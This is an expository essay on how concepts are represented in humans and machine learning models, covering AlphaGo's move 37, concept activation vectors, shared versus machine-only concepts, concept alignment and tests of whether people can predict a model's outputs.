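# Shared and Model-Specific Concepts Between Humans and Machine Learning Systems

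## What a concept is, for people and for models

Loosely, a concept is a reusable way of grouping or judging things that can guide what its holder does. People have concepts such as *beak*, *metro* and *stalemate*. Trained machine learning models also group and judge things, and researchers have found patterns inside them that correspond to many human concepts. But a given model may lack some human concepts, and it may have concepts that nobody else has. The standard example of something only a machine had comes from the board game Go.

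In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Move 37 of the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026), one of AlphaGo's creators, calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, writing that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. The professional player An Younggil also admired the move, but thought control of the game passed back and forth several times before the endgame. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw this move.

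In a talk reported in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), the interpretability researcher Been Kim placed AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in the region that only machines have a representation for. The move's rarity and strength are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, but it gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, so rarity doesn't show that a move depends on a concept people lack. Strength doesn't show it either. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) also cites move 37 as machine-only knowledge, but it lists computing power among several possible sources of superhuman play. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations, and a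 deep enough search can find a surprising move without any new concept.

Better evidence would be something inside the program that recurs across many positions, affects which moves the program picks, and is unknown to Go players. Looking for it requires a way to describe the inside of a network and a view of what counts as a concept.

### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. For a given input $x$, a layer with $d$ units produces $d$ numbers, called its activations, which form a vector $h(x)$, a point in $d$-dimensional space. At each layer, photographs of a pelican and a bus give different points. In AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against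 itself, the main trunk has 20 blocks, and each adds its output to the vector it receives. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could therefore follow a chess position through the network, one vector per block.

A direction in this space is itself a vector $v$. The product $v \cdot h(x)$ measures how far the activations for $x$ lie along it. Much of the field assumes that concepts are encoded linearly, meaning that a concept corresponds to a direction: the projection onto $v$ tells roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations pushes the model's behaviour the same way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, separate a strong and a weak version of this assumption. In the strong version all concepts work like this, and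 the activations are approximately a sum of concept directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i,$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the input. In the weak version only some concepts do.

Researchers look for concepts in directions rather than single units because single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This hypothesis remains unproven for large language models. The strong linear assumption faces more serious problems, since researchers have found representations that need curved or multi-dimensional structures. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. Schut and colleagues rely on linearity but call it a strong assumption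 and accept that they may miss concepts stored in other ways.

Research in this area often uses probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, without changing the network. McGrath and colleagues trained one on 50,000 to 100,000 chess positions to predict whether the player to move still has both bishops, then tested it on new positions. A high score shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

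A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activation vectors from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature and guess what it stands for. Because the autoencoder is trained without labels, a feature might match something people have no word for, or little that is meaningful.

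### Five accounts of a beak

Logicians can identify a concept with its extension, the set of all cases to which it applies, so that the concept *beak* is the set of all beaks. Sutton and Cristianini (2020), in *On the Learnability of Concepts*, apply this definition to words and count any subset of a vocabulary as a concept. Under this definition, "mom, kill, exit" is as much a concept as "mom, brother, cousin".

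To tell such lists apart, the experimenters tested whether a linear classifier trained on half of a list could pick out the other half from among random words. The classifier received each word as an embedding, a vector that an algorithm derives from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. With one standard set of embeddings, accuracy was between 88% and 94% on ten lists compiled by psychologists, on subjects such as family, anger and work. Random lists averaged 50%, and the best of a thousand reached 55%. When the experimenters replaced the embeddings with random vectors, accuracy on the psychologists' lists also dropped to about 50%, even though the lists contained the same words. Whether a set is usable as a concept therefore depends on how the system using it represents the members, which a list of the members doesn't show.

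An intension is a set of conditions that a thing must meet. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) contrasts defining *metro* by pointing to every metro system on earth with defining *tree* by properties such as having a stem and growing roots. For *beak*, the condition might be "a hard, toothless covering on an animal's jaws". Unlike a finite list, this condition also covers beaks that nobody has seen yet. However, Freiesleben notes that conditions require more basic concepts, and applying this one requires knowing what a jaw is.

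Experimenters usually treat a concept as a function. McGrath and colleagues define it as a function $c(x)$ from the network's input to a number, and their bishop example returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. For *beak*, $c(x) = 1$ if photograph $x$ shows a beak. The function can also measure degree, such as how mobile a player's pieces are. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) uses values from −1 to +1 and treats the concept as a property of the example, independent of a model's predictions. The yes/no version is the concept's extension, restricted to inputs the model can receive. Defining a concept this way makes testing easy, but somebody has to write the function or label the pictures, and so must already have the concept. This makes the definition an awkward starting point for finding concepts nobody has.

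A concept vector represents a concept as a direction in a model's activation space. To find the vector for *beak*, a researcher collects pictures that show beaks (about 50 examples per concept is typical in one widely used dataset) and a larger set of random pictures, runs both through the network up to some layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) gives the standard definition of the concept activation vector as the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the beak side. The vector is specific to one layer of one model. Another network has its own beak vector in a space with different axes, and people don't have one in this sense.

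Finally, Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means information that is useful for some task, and "unit" means that it is minimal, with the irrelevant parts removed. In their example, someone who has grasped the concept *beak* can identify beaks in birds. In the earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the learner uses the concept to identify birds. That is the better illustration, because identifying birds is a further task, beyond recognizing beaks, that the concept helps with. Their practical criterion is transfer, which means that one agent can pass the concept to another and the second then does better. A grouping that doesn't help with any task fails this test, even if its boundary is sharp.

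### Where the accounts disagree

If a dataset contains only photographs of whole, living birds, then every animal in it has a beak and feathers. The functions *has a beak* and *has feathers* return the same value for every picture, so a vector fitted to one set of labels fits the other equally well. But the two concepts differ in meaning, and the functions would return different values for a turtle, which has a beak but no feathers.

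Philosophers and database designers have a standard solution to this problem. *The Arabic Ontology* (2022), a database of Arabic word meanings, treats a concept as a function from possible states of affairs to sets of things, and counts two concepts as the same only if they have the same instances in every state of affairs. This definition handles the turtle example, even in a world where nobody has photographed a turtle, but it is still too coarse for some cases. In ordinary plane geometry, every equilateral triangle is equiangular and vice versa in every possible situation, yet a child can understand one description without the other.

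The problem is immediate for a model because its training data cover only a small part of what could happen. Freiesleben mentions a network that may learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If snow and wolves always appear together in the training pictures, the network's correct answers don't show which of the two it learned. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity when they build the data. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird pictures with ten classes. Each class is defined by exactly one part, such as the wings or the beak, while the other parts vary at random. *ConceptBasis* (2026) instead uses a statistical method, fitting directions for all the labelled concepts jointly to control for concepts that tend to occur together, but no regression can separate two labels that agree on every input.

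Conversely, one extension can yield several vectors. Pahde and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a vector to the same labels. The usual classifier looks for the direction that best predicts the label from the activations. Their alternative looks for the direction that best predicts the activations from the label. For a yes/no concept, this is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it.

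A two-dimensional example shows why these differ. Suppose beaks shift the activations along the horizontal axis, while an irrelevant feature, such as the photograph's brightness, scatters them along a line at 45 degrees to it. The difference of averages points along the horizontal axis. The classifier's direction turns away from the scattered line because that separates the two groups better, and if brightness is nearly the only noise, it ends up almost 45 degrees from the horizontal. Pahde and colleagues found the same split in an image network on three datasets where they controlled the concept and so knew its true direction. The difference of averages lay closer to that direction at every layer they tested, but the classifier's vector was better at telling the cases apart, so the choice of beak vector depends on what it is for.

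A concept activation vector also depends on the comparison class. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) treats the vector as relative, pointing from one concept to another, so comparing *beak* with *snout* may give a different direction from comparing *beak* with *wing*. Even when the comparison class is random pictures, a different random batch gives a somewhat different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that under mild conditions this variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so it is sampling noise that more random examples reduce. Changing the layer or the set of beak pictures also changes the vector, and adding random pictures does not remove those differences.

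Distinct concepts can also have nearly the same vector. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built 1,036 concept vectors from short stories, each written to show one end of a contrast. In Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, the vectors for warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference had a cosine of 0.943, an angle of about 19 degrees. To measure noise, the experimenters split each concept's stories in half, built a vector from each half, and compared the two. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbouring concept was more than 2.4 times the noise, so the directions are reliably different. But we can't tell from the geometry alone how different two directions have to be to count as two concepts.

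### A definition that needs no human description

Many definitions of a concept in interpretability research depend on human understanding. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) by default treats a concept as a notion that can be described in natural language. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) acknowledges that a precise definition is not easy, and one of its criteria is that different people associate similar meanings with a concept. Such definitions are reasonable when the aim is to explain a model's decisions to its users. But they also make a machine-only concept nearly a contradiction in terms, which would settle the question about move 37 before anyone had examined the program.

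Barez and colleagues do not require concepts to be understandable to people, though some are. They define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different instances or contexts, even if it has no natural human description. Their example is the word "bank", which is not itself a concept because it can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and a reader may need the rest of the sentence to tell which. *Financial institution* is a concept because it is the same unit of information wherever it occurs.

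This choice lets researchers treat the existence of machine-only concepts as an empirical question. It gives them a reason to search a model without a list of human labels, and it lets them call a pattern a concept before anyone can put it into words. It also helps make sense of the surplus of vectors. Barez and colleagues distinguish a concept from the structures in activation space that represent it. They call these structures features, a term they use for more than the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In their example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but there may be other structures for refusal that nobody has found. On this view, several different beak vectors can all be partial traces of one concept.

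The word "identify" makes the definition unclear, because without a human description it isn't obvious who or what determines that two instances contain the same unit. In practice researchers use a probe or a sparse autoencoder, so the concept is only as good as the tool. Barez and colleagues are not entirely consistent, since they argue that concepts need not be human-interpretable but a few paragraphs later introduce features as representations of human-interpretable concepts. They also observe that most interpretability research still focuses on concepts people readily understand.

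Under this definition, AlphaGo could have had a concept that no Go player could name. Move 37 alone doesn't establish that it did, because a concept has to be reusable and Move 37 was one move in one game. The evidence would have to come from other positions in which the same unit shaped AlphaGo's play.

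## Shared, human-only and machine-only concepts

Questions such as whether AlphaGo had a concept that no Go player had are usually illustrated with a diagram from the 2022 talk in which Been Kim discussed move 37. The diagram has two partly overlapping circles, H for people and M for machines. Schut and colleagues adopted it for their work on AlphaZero and labelled its regions in set notation, where a minus sign means "but not in".

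- **M ∩ H** contains shared concepts, which both people and a given model have. Many ordinary chess concepts are candidates, since McGrath and colleagues could read them from AlphaZero's activations after training.
- **H − M** contains human-only concepts, which people have and the model lacks. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because, on their account, it had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk.
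- **M − H** contains machine-only concepts, which the model has and no person has yet. Kim put move 37 here.

These definitions don't specify what the members are, whose concepts make up H, which model M is, or when a human concept and a machine concept count as the same.

### What the circles contain

Move 37 is a single move rather than a concept. Kim's example for the human circle, "this dog is fluffy", is a statement, so it is not obviously a concept either (Kim, 2023, *Model Interpretability & Editing*, Stanford lecture). Schut and colleagues use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably in their 2023 preprint because, they reason, a representational space gives rise to knowledge and abilities. In the 2025 version, H and M are vocabularies, which include concepts, knowledge and the capabilities these enable.

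The choice matters because M − H is easy to fill if facts and capabilities count. A chess program evaluates millions of positions that nobody has seen. Its judgment that White is better in one of them may be new to every player, but it uses only concepts that players already have. Schut and colleagues also count new connections between existing concepts as superhuman knowledge, so a discovery in their M − H need not involve any concept that people lack.

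Even if the circles contain only concepts, we still have to decide how to count combinations of them. Chess players have the concepts *queen sacrifice* and *long-term advantage*, but it is unclear whether they also have *queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage* if nobody has ever thought of it. If H contains every combination people could form from their existing concepts, very little will fall outside it. If H contains only the combinations somebody has actually used, M − H can include many trivial concepts, such as *a knight on f3 and an odd number of pawns*. Requiring concepts to be useful excludes these but doesn't settle whether the queen sacrifice combination belongs in H. Schut and colleagues concede that judging novelty is partly subjective because a complex new chess concept may be closely related to familiar, more general ones.

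### Which people, which model, and when

H would be tiny if it contained only the concepts that every person has. For example, Rane, Bruna and colleagues describe young children who think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour in equal amounts. They say these children lack the adult concept of volume. If H instead includes any concept that at least one person has, it is much larger than any one person's set of concepts. The term *machine-only* needs this wider definition, because a concept that even one chess master has is not machine-only.

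Researchers cannot examine what every person knows, so they use a proxy. Schut and colleagues treat the long history of chess knowledge as an estimate of H and use grandmasters as its frontier. Chess suits this approach because ratings and tournaments show who the best players are. Kim (2023) points out in *Alignment and Interpretability* that even good doctors disagree, so it is unclear whose concepts should count as the frontier in medicine. Even in chess, game records show the moves people played but not the ideas they considered and rejected.

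M is just as hard to define. A concept may be readable at one layer of a network and not at another. It may also appear during training. McGrath and colleagues found that many human chess concepts become readable at around the same time, in what may be a critical period, so an early saved copy of AlphaZero has fewer of them than the finished program. When Schut and colleagues needed a copy that lacked a certain concept, they took the latest one that matched the finished network's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it, but a copy just above that cutoff would have differed very little. AlphaZero and AlphaGo also use search, so the whole program may follow a plan that the network alone would miss.

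Both circles also change as people and models learn. Kim's example of a concept that is hard to translate is the Korean *jeong*, which Kim places between liking and love, never romantic and always slow to develop. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes it slightly differently, as affection that develops over time and sometimes mixes love with hate. Reading both explanations conveys part of the concept, and living in Korea for a few years would presumably convey more. Words can also help people share concepts, since *Mind Melds* reports that verbal labels make people's representations more alike. A machine-only concept stops being machine-only once a person fully learns it, which is what Schut and colleagues were trying to achieve with their grandmasters. A claim that a concept belongs in M − H therefore needs to specify a date, a model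 and a group of people.

### When two concepts count as one

M ∩ H contains only concepts that belong to both sets, so it presupposes that a person and a network can have the very same concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether there is one concept of being a star or whether each person might have their own. If a concept is a particular idea in a particular mind, no two people share any concepts, let alone a person and a model. Concepts can be shared only if they are types, so that your idea and mine can be instances of the same concept. Something then has to determine when two ideas are of the same type.

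Two concepts can refer to the same thing and still differ, as with equilateral and equiangular triangles. In the example from *Two constraints on a theory of concepts*, Lois Lane has separate concepts of Superman and Clark Kent, who are the same person. Sharing a concept therefore requires more than referring to the same thing, and Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, contrast two accounts of what else is needed. On the matching account, two people share a concept if they understand it in matching ways, for example by applying it to the same cases and drawing the same inferences. On the relational account, which they defend, people share a concept when memory and communication link their thoughts into one continuing tradition. Two people can then share the concept *Macron* even if one of them refuses to believe that he is president of France.

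Schroeter and Schroeter are writing about people, but their distinction also matters for machines. AlphaZero taught itself chess and never communicated with a chess player, so on the relational account it would share no chess concepts with people, however closely its play matched theirs. A language model has a stronger claim to sharing human concepts because it learned from human writing, although it is debatable whether that makes it a participant in the tradition. Comparisons of labels, activations or moves all test for matching, which comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much matching is enough for a concept to count as shared.

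### Dogs, wolves and two kinds of overlap

Two kinds of set are easy to confuse here. H is a set of concepts that includes *dog*, while the extension of *dog* is a set of dogs. The circles H and M overlap if people and the model have some concept in common. Circles for the extensions of the human concept *dog* and of some feature in a model overlap if some images fall under both. The part of the feature's circle that lies outside the human one contains images, such as pictures of wolves, not machine-only concepts.

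Suppose there are 1,000 images, and people call 100 of them "dog". A model's feature fires on 80 of those and on 40 wolves, which are the only wolves in the collection. One common measure of agreement divides the overlap of the two extensions by their union:

$$\frac{|\text{dog} \cap \text{feature}|}{|\text{dog} \cup \text{feature}|} = \frac{80}{100 + 40} = \frac{80}{140} \approx 0.57.$$

With the wolves removed from the test set, the result is 80/100, or 0.80. An experimenter who counts a concept as shared at 0.7 or above would reach opposite verdicts on the same pair depending on whether the wolves were included, although neither the people nor the model had changed. The feature reaches 0.7 only if the test set contains 14 wolves or fewer.

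Failing the test wouldn't make the feature machine-only either. People also have the concept *dog or wolf*, which covers 140 of the original images, and the feature fires on 120 of them, for a score of 0.86. The low score for *dog* therefore came from comparing the feature with the wrong human concept. Once the wolves are removed, *dog* and *dog or wolf* cover the same 100 images and both score 0.80, so the test can no longer distinguish them. Simple agreement is a poor substitute for overlap. The feature matches the human concept *dog* on 940 of the original 1,000 images, or 94%, mostly because both exclude the images that contain neither dogs nor wolves.

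Similarity above a cut-off also isn't transitive, as sameness has to be. Suppose Ann calls images 1 to 100 dogs, Ben calls 11 to 110 dogs, and Carla calls 21 to 120 dogs. Ann and Ben score 90/110, or 0.82, and so do Ben and Carla, but Ann and Carla score only 80/120, or 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.7, Ann's concept counts as the same as Ben's, and Ben's as the same as Carla's, but Ann's doesn't count as the same as Carla's. A relation like this can't sort concepts into types, which a literal intersection of H and M would require. M ∩ H is better read as shorthand for "similar enough, on these cases, by this measure".

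### Is anything exactly shared?

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that any concept is exactly shared, and expect that even those that seem shared would differ on careful inspection. Their example is OpenAI's 2017 "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activation tracked fairly well whether text was positive or negative. They think its concept probably differs systematically from human sentiment, so they would give it a new name. They assume that human and machine concepts generally differ and don't try to prove it. If they are right and only exact matches count as shared, M ∩ H is empty and every human concept is human-only.

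By that standard people would share very few concepts with each other. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Half of the participants judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person saw 36 pairs twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. A statistical model then grouped people whose answers looked alike, allowing for this inconsistency. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two randomly chosen people had a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same group for an animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. Participants were mostly unaware of how much they differed. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of others to agree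 with them.

A group in this study is a pattern of similarity judgements, and calling it a concept is a further step. Two people could disagree about whales and penguins and still pick out the same birds as finches. Schroeter and Schroeter could describe them as sharing one concept but understanding it differently. The results do show that people also differ from one another when their judgements are examined closely, so differences between a person and a model don't show that the two fail to share a concept in the everyday sense.

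People also don't seem to need exactly matching concepts to communicate. In *Avoiding Conflict*, Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) cite the linguist William Labov's finding that people draw the boundaries between cups, mugs and bowls in different places. People can still ask each other for a cup. Kabbach and Herbelot trained models of word meaning on different collections of text, as stand-ins for speakers with different experience. Adjusting a model to better fit human similarity ratings did not reliably make its overall structure more like another model's. They conclude that communication may need only compatible concepts, meaning ones that don't cause conflict in use. The study used word statistics and did not test people in conversation, so the result is suggestive at best. Kabbach and Herbelot also acknowledge that if any overlap is enough, calling two concepts similar means almost nothing.

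Whether a model shares a concept well enough depends on what the concept is used for. The dog feature may be good enough for sorting a family's pet photographs, since no wolves will turn up, but it is useless for a camera that should warn a shepherd about wolves and ignore the sheepdog. Rane, Bruna and colleagues propose human agreement as the benchmark, so an AI system should share a concept at least as well as people typically do. Two people may picture different apples, one red and sweet and the other green and tart, and still understand each other when they talk about apples. This benchmark is sensible, but average agreement is not enough, because it matters where the disagreements fall. Two people might disagree about a few blurry puppies while a model disagrees with both of them about every wolf, and the total number of disagreements could be the same in each case. Hewitt and colleagues'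 objection therefore still holds in part, because a machine's version of sentiment may differ from a person's in ways that another person's version would not.

### Do concepts have to come before values?

The question of how much sharing is enough matters most for value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Kim thinks this would be easier, though still not easy, if M and H were the same. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that a system must align its concepts with people's in order to align its values, because what people value, and even what they can value, depends on the concepts they use.

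They develop the argument for inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people want from what they do. An observer sees someone's path $\zeta$ and estimates the reward function $R$, which says how much the person values each outcome. The standard method assumes that people plan using $T$, the true rules about which actions lead where. Rane and colleagues let the person plan with a simplified version, $\tilde{T}$, and infer it together with the reward:

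$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she does know will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

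The experimenters turned this into mazes made of blocks, some with light-coloured notches that one can walk through. In the hardest scenario, a simulated walker prefers the pink goal but doesn't understand that it can walk through notches, so it reaches pink in one of three mazes and goes to yellow in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. Of 100 human participants, 70% also got this scenario right, and 98% or 99% got each of the other three right. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the standard one, but each correlation is based on four scenarios.

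Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much worse a system could do by assuming the wrong rules. With rewards between −1 and 1, it is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest mismatch between $T$ and $\tilde{T}$, where $\gamma$ is the weight given to future rewards. The bound limits the possible loss but doesn't show that any loss occurs. For an open door that Alice believes is closed, the mismatch is 2, the maximum. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 180, although no two ways of acting could differ in value by more than 20. The simulation is better evidence of a loss, because the standard method fails in it.

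However, Alice has the concepts *door* and *unlocked*, and just doesn't know the fact that this building is open. Several of the paper's practical examples are similar, such as people who don't apply for financial support because they have never heard of it. The maze is closer to a conceptual case, because the walker treats light and dark squares as one kind of thing. Still, the experiment mainly shows that inferring people's preferences requires some idea of how they see their situation, which is true and important but a weaker claim than the one in the title.

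The joint method doesn't share the walker's concepts either. It distinguishes notches from solid blocks, and it succeeds because it infers that the walker may not. An observer can represent another's view without adopting it. People can also share a value but lack a common concept for applying it. A child and an adult may both want everyone to have the same amount of juice but disagree about which glass has more. Their shared value won't produce shared behaviour until the child learns about volume.

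It is also doubtful that concepts must be aligned before values, as "prerequisite" suggests. The joint method estimates concepts and rewards at the same time, from the same path. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes value alignment as an iterative, two-way process, which leaves room for people and systems to correct concepts and values together. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a system needs the particular concepts a value applies to, in a form good enough to recognize the relevant cases. If Rane, Bruna and colleagues are right about the Uber crash, a rule against hitting pedestrians could not have protected someone the car did not recognize as a pedestrian.

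## When people can be said to have a concept

Calling a concept machine-only means claiming that no person has it, which requires a standard for what having a concept involves. Four obvious candidates are having a word for the concept, sorting new cases correctly, using the concept in a task, and being able to communicate it. A person can meet some of these standards but not others.

Knowing the word for a concept is the weakest sign that someone has the concept. A beginner can repeat the word *stalemate* without recognizing one on the board, and someone who has never heard of a *fork* can still win at noughts and crosses by threatening two lines at once. Names do matter for understanding, though. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) gave people rules that a computer had learned, and found that comprehension depended on both a rule's complexity and whether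 parts of it lacked names.

Sorting and use are better criteria, and Freiesleben treats both as essential. On this view, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult problems she has never seen before. She may manage positive numbers but not negative ones, so having a concept comes in degrees. Either criterion can mislead on its own. Someone can pick out the animals with beaks by looking for feathers, as long as there are no turtles, which have beaks but no feathers. A chess player can find a winning move by brute calculation, without the concept that would have made it obvious.

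### Freiesleben's definition

Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. *Metro* easily qualifies, but tacit skills, forgotten concepts and concepts that take a paragraph to state are harder to classify.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that native speakers speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules. For example, most English speakers say "big red ball" and never "red big ball", but few could explain why. If communicating a concept means stating its rule, the concept behind this habit wasn't a human concept until a grammarian wrote it down, which seems wrong. Communicating could instead mean getting someone else to sort cases the same way, which a speaker can do by correcting a learner's mistakes. This looser reading is better, because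 under the stricter one, a concept that millions of people use every day could count as "machine-only" if a model had it.

An experiment with a board game shows how much better people can be at using a concept than at stating it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three copies of one resource. Afterwards they showed participants some of their own moves and asked them to describe the strategy behind them. In positions that take three moves to win, 49 of the 86 moves were correct, but none of the 86 written descriptions met the experimenters' standard. Some of the correct moves were probably lucky guesses. The standard also required descriptions to match a computer's rule, so a player who described a different but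 sound method would have failed it.

The definition is in the present tense, so it excludes concepts that people once had but have forgotten. A hundred years ago nobody had the concept *smartphone*. Freiesleben also suggests that people 100,000 years ago had rich concepts related to hunting that nobody understands today. If a model trained on animal tracks learned one of these, the definition would classify the concept as machine-only because no living person has it. "Rediscovered" would be a better description, but we would have no way to know that people once had the concept.

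A long definition is less of a problem. A judge may need a paragraph to state when a contract is unfair and still apply the concept every week, so it is plainly a human concept. But someone who can follow a long definition line by line and can't apply it has only a description of the concept.

### Guessing the model's verdict

To apply these criteria, somebody must already know which cases the concept covers. For a concept found in a model, the model's outputs can show which cases those are. Kim and colleagues propose testing whether people can predict these outputs. Let $c(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, for example whether it would rate a piece of writing as good. A person studies the concept, then guesses $\hat{c}(x)$ for each new input. The score is the share of inputs on which $\hat{c}(x) = c(x)$. Someone who has learned that the model rates flowery language highly should predict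 its ratings better than someone who hasn't.

When participants predict a model's answer, the correct prediction is whatever the model would say, even if it is wrong. In a bird-recognition study, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore scores predictions separately from correct identifications, since a participant can name the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's mistake.

A high score can be misleading. If a bird classifier is right 90% of the time, an experienced birdwatcher who knows nothing about it can predict its answers with 90% accuracy just by naming the birds correctly. If a chess concept applies to 2% of positions, answering "no" every time scores 98%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case in which large language models (LLMs) stood in for people. The model under study had got half of the test items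 wrong, so giving the correct answer every time would score 0.5. On several datasets, the LLMs scored above 0.7 after seeing only a task description and the category names, with no explanation of the model and none of its answers. To score that high, they must have shared at least 40% of the model's errors.

People can also predict some of a network's classifications that look strange. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) used 48 "fooling images", strange patterns that a network classifies as familiar objects. For each image, two hundred people chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. A strange classification therefore isn't good evidence that the network's concept is foreign to people. But people may not share the concept either, since noticing a rough resemblance is enough to pick the network's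 label over a random one.

Scores therefore mean little without a comparison. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the experimenters had built the questions. Without explanations, it ranged from 36% for one type of question to 82% for another.

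Sometimes researchers cannot query $c$ because they have no way to get the model's output for a new case. Kim and colleagues then fall back on task performance, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating goes up. This is much weaker evidence, because ratings rise with ordinary practice, and a player who has fully grasped a concept may gain nothing if it seldom comes up. Schut and colleagues' study of grandmasters falls between the two methods, since it scored players on whether they chose AlphaZero's moves.

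### Does the explanation add anything?

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard in 1988, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recommends it for judging machine discoveries. In Michie's terms, a weak learner improves its predictions from data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people well enough that they do better than they would by studying only the data.

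Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, state this as a difference between two randomly chosen groups:

$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h > 0.$$

Here $\tau_h$ is the average score on new cases for people who briefly studied examples, and $\tau_{ex}$ is the average for people who studied the machine's explanation. Neither group can look back at the material during the test. If the explanation group scores 0.70 and the examples group 0.55, then $E_{ex} = 0.15$, and the experimenters still have to check that a gap this size is unlikely to be due to chance. Subtracting $\tau_h$ removes the effect of what people already knew or could work out from the examples, which the plain prediction score includes.

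$E_{ex}$ can also be negative. In the Island Game, 29 people received explanations of a computer-learned strategy and another 29 saw only positions and correct answers. The group given explanations did better on wins in two moves (p = 0.028), where the short rule is to make a move that creates two threats and leaves the opponent with none. On wins in three moves, the same group got worse after the lesson (p = 0.005). That rule has seven clauses, and Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of it because it was too much to take in.

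The 2025 study tested whether LLMs could write the explanations. The concept was a strategy for finding faults: choose the test that splits the remaining suspects most evenly. If $p$ is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the test yields

$$H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. Splitting eight suspects four and four yields 1 bit, while splitting them six and two yields about 0.81. A program first learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Two LLMs trained on computer code put the rules into plain English, another LLM condensed the results into an explanation, and LLM judges scored the candidates. Human experts made the final choice, which was just as well, because several high-scoring explanations of one task ignored the structure of the circuit.

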